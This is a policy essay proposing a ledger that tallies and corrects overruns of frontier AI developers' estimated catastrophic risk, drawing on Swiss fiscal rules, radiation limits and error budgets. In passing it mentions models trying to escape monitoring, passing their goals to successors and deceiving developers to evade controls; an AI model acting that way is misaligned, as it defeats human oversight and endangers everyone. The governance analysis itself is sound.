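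After a year ends, Swiss officials know what the Confederation received and spent, and only the cyclical factor is still an estimate. No comparable figures become known for AI risk, and the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. If a developer's monthly probability of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.001, a year without one shifts the odds only from 50:50 to 53:47 in favour of the lower figure.

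Assessors therefore have to work from other evidence. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries, and criticises current AI assessments for testing selectively and leaving assumptions undocumented. The method typically breaks an accident into steps and estimates the probability of each. In an invented example, a model has a 5 per cent chance each month of trying to escape its monitoring, the monitoring fails in 10 per cent of attempts, and 20 per cent of successful escapes prove irreversible. Multiplying these gives a hazard of about 0.001 a month. The result is no more reliable than its inputs, but anyone who later disputes the entry can see which step to change.

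Automated forecasts could supply figures more often. Under Abaluck's proposal, the AI evaluators would also forecast more common events, such as release dates, benchmark results and non-catastrophic security incidents, so that regulators could check their accuracy. Regulators would use several evaluators built on different models and hide their identities from developers, to make collusion harder. Abaluck found that, as of June 2026, the best AI forecasters were comparable to the median member of the public but still worse than proven human forecasters, and recommended using both AI and human forecasters.

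Accurate forecasts of common events would be reassuring, but a forecaster can predict release dates well and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of an event that has never happened.

A ledger would also have to convert the forecasts before adding them up. A 10 per cent risk over the next 12 months is a cumulative hazard of 0.105. If an evaluator repeated that forecast every month for a year and the ledger added all 12, the total would be 1.26, because overlapping periods would be counted more than once. Only the one-month forecasts can be added to a monthly tally without adjusting for overlap.

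The forecasts also depend on the developer carrying out its current plans. If it cancels a risky training run, the original forecast includes danger that nobody faced. As in Switzerland, officials would need to calculate the risk twice, once from the plans before the month begins and again from what the developer actually did.

Disagreement among the assessors may be harder to deal with. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 exercise in which forecasters sceptical of AI risk and forecasters concerned about it tried to resolve their differences. The two groups' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe started about 20 percentage points apart, and the exercise narrowed the gap by only about 1 point.

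When assessors disagree this much, the choice of assessors could decide whether a company has breached its ceiling. If one assessor estimates the hazard at 0.001 and another at 0.020, the equal-weight average is 0.0105, just above a ceiling of 0.01. Giving the first assessor 60 per cent of the weight lowers the average to 0.0086, and the company gets a credit.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls the use of such numbers speculation disguised by "pseudo-quantification". This is a serious objection to a ledger, which would add uncertain figures together and impose a duty based on the total. Using the same assessors and method every month would make changes over time more informative, but it would not correct a constant bias. If assessors always reported a tenth of the true hazard, a developer could exceed the ceiling for years while accumulating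 credit. Overestimating trend GDP has a similar but milder effect on the Swiss account.

### How an entry could be restated

Assessors often learn more about a month after it has ended. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, also saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been a more informative description than "less than 2".

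In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

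These findings concern the pace of progress, so a ledger would need a formula to convert them into hazard. In Gan's model, the monthly step hazard rises in proportion to the pace. Apart from METR's range, the figures below are invented. Suppose assessors first estimate a developer's hazard at 0.008 a month, half of it step hazard, when the ceiling is 0.010, and later learn that progress was faster than they had assumed.

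| Actual pace (1 = first assumption) | Restated hazard | Restated entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0080 | +0.0020 |
| 1.3 | 0.0092 | +0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.0120 | −0.0020 |
| 3 | 0.0160 | −0.0060 |

METR's range runs from a small credit to a debit of more than half the ceiling. A single restated figure would hide that spread, so the ledger should include the range as well.

A ledger does have an advantage over a threshold here, because it would record similar accelerations as similar amounts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, observed or expected, if AI is plausibly the cause. Accelerations of 1.97 and 2.03 fall on opposite sides of that threshold, but their ledger entries would be almost identical. Cotra judged from METR's findings that the company had already crossed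 the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Discoveries about safeguards can change past entries too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter. In a monthly ledger, eleven entries would have needed correction.

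Each correction should leave the original figure visible and give the date and reason for the change, as METR did on a smaller scale earlier in 2026. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original, explained the differences and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A ledger should also record corrections based on new facts separately from those based on new methods. Otherwise a developer could gain a credit by persuading assessors to adopt a more lenient formula.

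The public would find many corrections hard to check, whereas the Swiss entries rest mostly on published figures. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to rely entirely on the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

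Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Restatements of past entries may therefore become larger while the hazard is increasing.

### What risk developers say they will accept

In December 2025, developers' own safety policies contained no suitable number for a regulator to use as the ceiling. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria and found none that combined a severity of harm with an acceptable probability. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and none described a process for deciding it.

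Some companies had quantified only the severity of harm. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company gave the probability of such harm it would accept, so these figures could not serve as risk ceilings. Google DeepMind said explicitly that it had set no acceptance criteria for the risk that its models pursue unintended goals.

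OpenAI's policy also contained a numerical threshold for AI that improves itself. The threshold was progress equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Like Anthropic's doubling, this measures speed, and assessors would have to convert it into a measure of hazard.

Anthropic and OpenAI also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors did. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might require less of itself if another developer had already created a similar danger without equivalent protection. A ceiling with such a clause would rise whenever the least careful company took more risk.

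Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and companies have since revised their policies. Anthropic, one of the highest-scoring companies, still expressed risk in words in its August 2026 report. ai.rud.is reports that its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". This would be a tenfold increase if "very low" meant a hazard of 0.0001 a month and "low" meant 0.001, but nobody could work out an amount to enter in a ledger from the words alone.

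The lack of numbers also makes enforcement harder. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Without a stated probability, a regulator cannot show that a developer exceeded its risk tolerance, or by how much.

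## Can an overrun of AI risk be made good later, and by what rules?

Later restraint can bring the total risk over a period back to the promised level, but it can't undo danger that people have already faced. Lower limits after an overrun still discourage further overruns and allow for the chance that the estimates are too low. A risk ledger would need stricter rules than the Swiss accounts, since hazard can rise much faster than spending and can't fall below zero.

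### A worked ledger

Suppose a regulator allows a developer a cumulative hazard of 0.12 a year for three years, or 0.36 in total. After year one, assessors revise that year's hazard to 0.16. The regulator lowers the ceilings for years two and three to 0.10 each, and the developer keeps to them.

| | As promised | Overrun, no correction | Overrun, then correction | Large overrun, then no risk at all |
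|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Year two | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Year three | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Three-year total | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Chance of catastrophe over all three years | 30.2% | 33.0% | 30.2% | 36.2% |
| Chance in years two and three, for those who survive year one | 21.3% | 21.3% | 18.1% | 0% |

With the correction, the ledger balance is −0.04 after year one, −0.02 after year two and zero after year three. As in Switzerland, this works only if assessors compare each year's hazard with the original ceiling of 0.12, not the reduced one.

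Although the totals are equal, the overrun moves risk earlier. It raises the chance of catastrophe in year one from 11.3 to 14.8 per cent, and the correction takes the same 3.5 points off the later years. Out of 1,000 possible histories, about 35 more end in catastrophe during year one, and nobody in those histories benefits from the lower ceilings that follow. People also lose more years of life in an earlier catastrophe than in a later one. By contrast, when the Swiss government overspends by 1 billion francs and later saves 1 billion, its debt returns to where it would have been, apart from interest.

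A developer can also make up only a limited amount each year. Its hazard can't fall below zero, so the most it can make up in a year is that year's whole allowance of 0.12. In the right-hand column the overrun is 0.33, but only 0.24 of the allowance remains. Even if the developer shut everything down after year one, total hazard would stay above the promised 0.36.

Such a large overrun is plausible if hazard rises as steeply as in Gan's model of AI development, where it reaches 1.20 a month at full speed. That rate would use up the whole three-year allowance in about nine days.

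### Is survived risk sunk?

An economist might object to correction on the grounds that past risk is a sunk cost, which later limits should ignore. Anyone alive at the start of year two has survived year one, so that year's hazard no longer threatens them. On this view, if 0.12 was the right limit for year two before the overrun, it is still right afterwards. Lowering it to 0.10 gives up some of the benefits of AI for a reduction in risk that the regulator had already judged not worth that loss.

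The objection is correct about the hazard itself. Past overspending leaves a debt on which the Swiss government pays interest, whereas a year of danger that ends without a catastrophe usually leaves no comparable burden. Exceptions, such as an overrun in which thieves copy a dangerous model, raise the hazard of later years, and assessors should count it in those years. The case for lower ceilings therefore has to rest on something other than the danger already survived.

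A duty to correct overruns could be justified as a deterrent. If the limits return to normal after every overrun, a developer that exceeds them keeps what it gained, such as a lead over its rivals. Having to correct the overrun takes away some of that gain. The Swiss version would be a weak deterrent because it adds no surcharge or interest, and months gained early in a race may be worth more than months given up later. A surcharge of half the overrun would lower the next two ceilings to 0.09. But fines could also deter overruns, and deterrence does little when the developer followed the assessors' figures and those figures were wrong.

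A regulator may also want to keep its promise about the total. People who accept a 30.2 per cent risk over three years want to know that an early overrun won't add to it, and a commitment to correct overruns gives them some assurance. This reason is weaker after year one, because even without a correction the survivors face a 21.3 per cent risk over the next two years, which is what they had accepted for those years. They would have reason to insist on a correction to 18.1 per cent mainly because a regulator that breaks this promise may break others.

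The best reply is that the assessors' error may recur. They first estimated year one's hazard at 0.12 and later revised it to 0.16, so their original method missed a quarter of the hazard. If the same method gives 0.12 for year two, the true figure may again be 0.16. To keep the true hazard at 0.12, the regulator would have to hold the estimate to 0.09, which is lower than the corrected ceiling. To restore the promised total as well, it would have to hold the estimate to 0.075. Someone who regards survived risk as sunk should still accept the 0.09 limit, because it concerns only future danger. But this reply supports better estimates more than it supports repayment, because it gives no further reason to keep the ceiling down once the assessors have fixed their method.

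### When a pause comes too late

The obvious way to work off an overrun is to pause the development of stronger models, but in Gan's model a pause that comes too late adds danger. A pause removes the danger of advancing to a stronger model, while the danger of running the current one continues. A month's pause at the start of the 18-month period lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117, because the safety research done in that month makes everything that follows safer. The benefit later shrinks, and from month 15.9 a pause raises the hazard, because by then the current model is very risky to run and little development remains for new research to make safer.

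These figures assume that the developer keeps its usual 5 per cent of computing power for safety research and later resumes development at the same pace. If it moves its other research computing power to safety during the pause, the pause remains useful only until month 16.7.

In Gan's full-speed case, a ledger that let early credits offset later overruns would require a correction only about three weeks before the end of the period. Pausing then would increase the total risk if the current model stayed in use, so the developer would also have to withdraw it. When a developer catches a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, the AI Futures Project recommends withdrawing the model until the developer has good safeguards, rather than just slowing down, though that would probably help too.

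A late pause also cannot undo a developer's breach of the hazard ceiling. Gan tests a year-long pause in a version of the model where AI progress triples the productivity of safety research, but half of the early knowledge loses its value. The best time to start is month 9.2 if there is no ceiling, but only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the hazard within a ceiling of 0.15 a month. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge, and later ones begin after the hazard has passed the ceiling.

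A ledger can therefore supplement limits set in advance but can't replace them. The AI Futures Project similarly wants forward-looking assessments, because nobody can learn from a single irreversible failure.

### Radiation doses and software errors

Employers already carry workers' radiation exposure forward from one year to the next. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie many national rules, limits a worker's dose to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. A worker who receives 45 in the first year may receive only 55 over the next four, an average of just under 14 a year.

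This rule protects the worker's long-term health. Regulators assume that every dose adds a little to the worker's cancer risk, so a low dose later keeps the total down but doesn't repair the damage from a high one. They also assume that one more millisievert adds about the same risk whatever the worker received before, so the sunk-risk objection applies here too. Regulators still limit the total, partly so that no single worker bears too much of the danger, which an employer can prevent by giving the next task to someone else. That reason doesn't carry over to an AI catastrophe, which would threaten everyone at once. Also, a dosimeter measures the worker's exposure, whereas assessors can only estimate AI hazard.

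Software teams track overruns over a shorter period, and for a much smaller danger. A team that runs an online service often sets a service-level objective (SLO), such as answering 99.9 per cent of requests correctly. The remaining 0.1 per cent is its error budget. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks halts all releases, except for urgent problems and security fixes, until the service meets its target again. The policy is meant to protect customers from repeated failures, not to punish the team. Google Cloud (2018) explains that a team can use the slower period to improve its testing and monitoring, then return safely to its original speed.

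Suppose a service handles 10 million requests in four weeks, and its error budget allows 10,000 of them to fail. An outage causes 15,000 failures, and the team stops releasing. Four weeks later the outage drops out of the calculation and releases can resume, although nobody has made up for the extra 5,000 failures. The budget limits the recent error rate but not the long-run total. Teams can run it on real data because small failures are common and usually do little lasting harm, whereas a ledger of catastrophic risk would have no examples of the event it is meant to prevent.

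Even ordinary failures can go uncounted. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes failure budgets for AI systems that vary with the seriousness of their use. Of 36 verifiable public incidents in its sample, 53 per cent were silent, meaning the monitoring in place did not detect them. The sample comes from court documents, regulatory filings and similar sources, so it doesn't show how common silent failures are in general.

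Bajaj also cites the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Auditors checked its output but treated it as true. A risk ledger could fail in the same way if its auditors checked the sums but not the estimates.

### Rule 1: Outsiders recalculate every entry

Independent assessors should forecast each month's risk and estimate it again later, and the ledger should record the later figure. The Swiss recalculation works the same way, so a government can't escape a debit by forecasting its receipts too optimistically. A developer that talked assessors into a low forecast would likewise lose the advantage once better evidence came in. A different team should make the second estimate, because the same people using the same method would tend to repeat their mistakes.

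The drawback is that a developer could respect every limit it received and still end up with a deficit. Google Cloud discusses the same problem for hardware outages, which software developers can do little about but which still hurt customers. A risk ledger should record the overrun whoever caused it, since the danger was just as great, but a developer shouldn't have to pay a fine for an error it had no way of noticing.

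Automated monitoring would not turn the second estimate into a measurement either. In Banerjee and Raju's system, someone still has to specify how harmful each outcome would be before the risk ratings mean anything.

The Swiss government keeps the compensation account itself, and has been able to change its estimate of trend GDP without a vote and overrule its auditors on withholding tax. A risk ledger should therefore fix its method for a set period, and neither the developer nor the assessors should have the final say on changes.

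### Rule 2: Every overrun has a fixed correction date

A developer should work off each overrun in equal steps by the end of the period the promised total covers. This is easier if assessors find the overrun early. In the three-year example, the monthly ceiling falls from 0.0100 to 0.0083 if they find it at the end of year one. If they find it halfway through year two, only 18 months remain and the ceiling has to fall to 0.0078.

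The Swiss correction periods of three years or more would be far too long for AI, since Gan's entire full-speed scenario lasts 18 months.

A fixed date can also force a correction at a bad moment, which in public finance means a recession. The Swiss Federal Council argued in 2013 that a rigid limit on government debt could conflict with other aims in a recession and lose public acceptance. For AI, the bad moment might be a month when a foreign rival is about to overtake, or when defenders need the strongest available model to find security flaws before attackers do. If everyone expects the government to suspend a rule under such pressure, the rule won't deter overruns.

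Swiss history gives more reason to fear delay, however, since Parliament allowed more time both when the debt brake first demanded painful cuts and after the pandemic. A risk ledger should also give each overrun its own deadline, so that a new overrun can't reset the deadline for old ones, as a new emergency can in Switzerland. Separate deadlines add some complexity, but that is a much smaller problem than a deficit carried forward indefinitely.

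### Rule 3: A large deficit stops development

A small deficit should lower the next ceilings, and a large one should stop the work that caused it. The regulator might set the threshold for a large deficit at 0.06, half the yearly allowance. A developer that exceeded it would have to stop training stronger models and withdraw or restrict its most dangerous ones until assessors accepted a plan for correction. Safety research and urgent fixes would continue, as security fixes do under Google's policy.

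Google Cloud describes a similar escalation for software. Automated alerts first warn the reliability engineers, who ask the developers for help if they can't meet the reliability target alone. If the 30-day budget runs out before anyone has found the cause, the engineers block releases. Gradual steps suit a risk ledger because its entries are uncertain. When the same evidence fits either a small credit or a large debit, a slightly negative balance isn't enough reason to shut down a company's research.

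But any threshold gives developers an incentive to push the estimate just below it, for example to 0.059 if they face a shutdown at 0.060. The regulator could make this harder by ordering a halt whenever a third of the assessors put the deficit above the threshold, but that would also cause more false alarms.

The Swiss threshold has never had any effect, because the account has always been in credit. A risk ledger therefore needs a maximum for each month's hazard that applies whatever the balance, like the yearly maximum of 50 millisieverts for radiation workers. If a deficit exceeds the whole remaining allowance, the regulator should announce that it can't keep the promised total, rather than hide the failure by extending the period until the figures fit.

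### Rule 4: Emergency risk has its own account

Governments may sometimes want to permit more risk than the ceiling allows. The AI Futures Project, for example, would relax the US limit if China accelerated, and would let US companies speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Such a decision should require a qualified majority in the legislature. Governments should record the extra risk in a separate account with its own deadline for offsetting it, as Switzerland does with extraordinary spending.

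Without a second account for emergency permits, a regulator under pressure could raise the ceiling and leave no record of the exception. Germany's control account has this gap, since it records no overrun for exempt defence spending. A second account may, however, lead people to treat the risk in it as a separate problem. If an emergency permit adds 0.05 to an ordinary hazard of 0.12, the chance of catastrophe that year rises from 11.3 to 15.6 per cent. The regulator should therefore always publish the sum of the two accounts.

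Switzerland's emergency account also shows that repayment is easily postponed. In 2013 the Swiss Federal Council acknowledged that the duty to repay out of ordinary savings had not yet undergone a real "acid test". The pandemic was such a test, and Parliament extended the deadline. The government also kept charging refugee costs to the account after they had become predictable.

Competition between countries is at least as predictable as those costs were, so a rival's steady progress should not be enough to justify an emergency permit for AI risk. A government that fears losing the race will find this restriction hard to accept, but without it the emergency could last as long as the race. Any permit should also lapse after a few months unless the legislature renews it.

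### Rule 5: Credits expire

A developer that stays below its ceiling shouldn't be able to save the difference for use much later. Even the Swiss rule, which forbids spending a credit but lets it cover later overruns, would be too lenient for AI. A developer could build up a large credit with weak early models before the serious danger begins.

Carrying debits forward but not credits may seem inconsistent. If the aim is a three-year total of 0.36, a hazard of 0.08 in year one leaves room for 0.14 in each of the next two years. Similarly, the radiation limit allows a worker with a low dose one year to receive more in another, up to the yearly maximum. Credits would also give developers a reason to keep reducing risk after meeting the ceiling.

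A low risk estimate for a weak model gives little assurance about a much stronger one. But ignoring all credits for estimates below the ceiling would penalise developers for assessors' random errors. Suppose a developer's hazard is always exactly at a ceiling of 0.010 a month, and assessors' estimates alternate each month between 0.002 too high and 0.002 too low. A ledger that counted only overruns would show a deficit of 0.012 after a year, even though the developer never exceeded the ceiling.

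A reasonable compromise is to let credits offset debits within the same year and cancel any credit left at the end of it. In Gan's full-speed case, cancelling the credit after month 12 would turn the balance negative by the end of month 15, about two months earlier than if the credit had been kept. A pause then would still lower the total risk slightly, but the hazard would already have been above the monthly ceiling for almost two months, so the ledger would still need the separate monthly maximum.

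The Swiss experience also suggests that credits should not be kept indefinitely, because the accumulated balance has weakened the duty to correct overruns and tempted politicians to propose new uses for it.

### Rule 6: No reset may cancel a deficit

The regulator may sometimes need to reset the ledger, for example when a transition period ends. Switzerland and Germany both did this by erasing a credit. The rules for a risk ledger should follow the German example and require the regulator to decide on a reset well in advance, before anyone can know the balance. The old entries should stay public so that outsiders can see what the regulator removed.

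There is also a case for cancelling some deficits. Assessors will improve their methods, and a figure based on a discredited method is a poor reason to restrict a company. But the regulator can recalculate the old entries and carry over the result, whether or not it favours the developer. The sunk-risk objection is also strongest for old deficits, because an overrun from five years ago reveals little about today's estimates. With fixed correction dates, though, a deficit would last that long only if someone had missed a deadline, and cancelling it would reward the delay.

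Raising the limit can also have the same effect as a reset, and this may have kept the Swiss account out of deficit in its first years. The regulator should therefore not raise the risk ceiling of a developer in deficit, except through the emergency procedure. A company might also try to escape a deficit by moving its models to a new subsidiary, so the deficit should follow the models.

### Who could keep the ledger?

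Illinois law provides some of what a ledger would need, but it sets no ceiling on risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of developers of the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

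The Act requires the developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, the fee can't depend on the findings, and the auditor must have access to unredacted documents. A ledger's assessors would need the same protections. But the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act's safety requirements, including the developer's own published safety framework, and assesses its internal controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to estimate the risk, and it doesn't authorise the auditor or the state's emergency management agency to set or lower a risk ceiling.

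Developers must also send the agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These are normally due every three months, which would suit a quarterly ledger, but a developer may specify another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's freedom of information law.

Incident reports arrive within 72 hours, but most reportable incidents involve death, injury or other serious harm, so the reports would reveal little about dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. One useful exception is an incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

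Illinois could still enforce a ledger indirectly. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If its framework contained a numerical ceiling and a duty to correct overruns, the auditor would have to check both, and the attorney general could sue over a breach.

Developers have little reason to volunteer for this. Most of the companies Stelling and colleagues assessed also made almost no commitment to look for unknown risks, so a ledger based on those companies' frameworks would count only the risks they had already listed. A developer that did adopt a ceiling could remove it later if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Even the higher penalty is less than 1 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the audit rules cover.

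Someone other than the developer therefore has to control the ceiling. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The legislature could fix the original ceiling and the correction formula after consulting companies and outside experts. Certified assessors would estimate the entries, and a public agency would keep the ledger and publish each reduced ceiling.

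The formula would determine the reduction, so officials would have less room to favour or punish a particular company. They could still influence the choice of assessors, so the agency shouldn't be able to dismiss one over an unwelcome estimate. The AI Futures Project suggests the government could certify outside auditors the way it approves the bodies that accredit colleges or classify ships. A new federal agency with the power to compel audits might need an act of Congress.

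The agency should also choose and pay the assessors. In Illinois the developer hires its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The state already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act, and a ledger agency could raise its money the same way.

A national ledger would work better than a state one, because a catastrophe caused by a model from elsewhere could also harm Illinois. The Act allows for this by letting developers comply with a designated federal law instead, if its requirements are substantially equivalent. A national ledger would still not cover foreign developers, and its ceilings on domestic developers might help foreign ones catch up.

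Software teams have learned that a budget also needs agreement before anyone exceeds it. According to Google's *Implementing SLOs*, everyone with a stake in the service must approve the target, the people responsible must agree that they can normally meet it, and the organisation must commit to acting on the result. Illinois law sets no numerical target for AI risk. Even if it did, developers could not yet know whether they could meet it, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.
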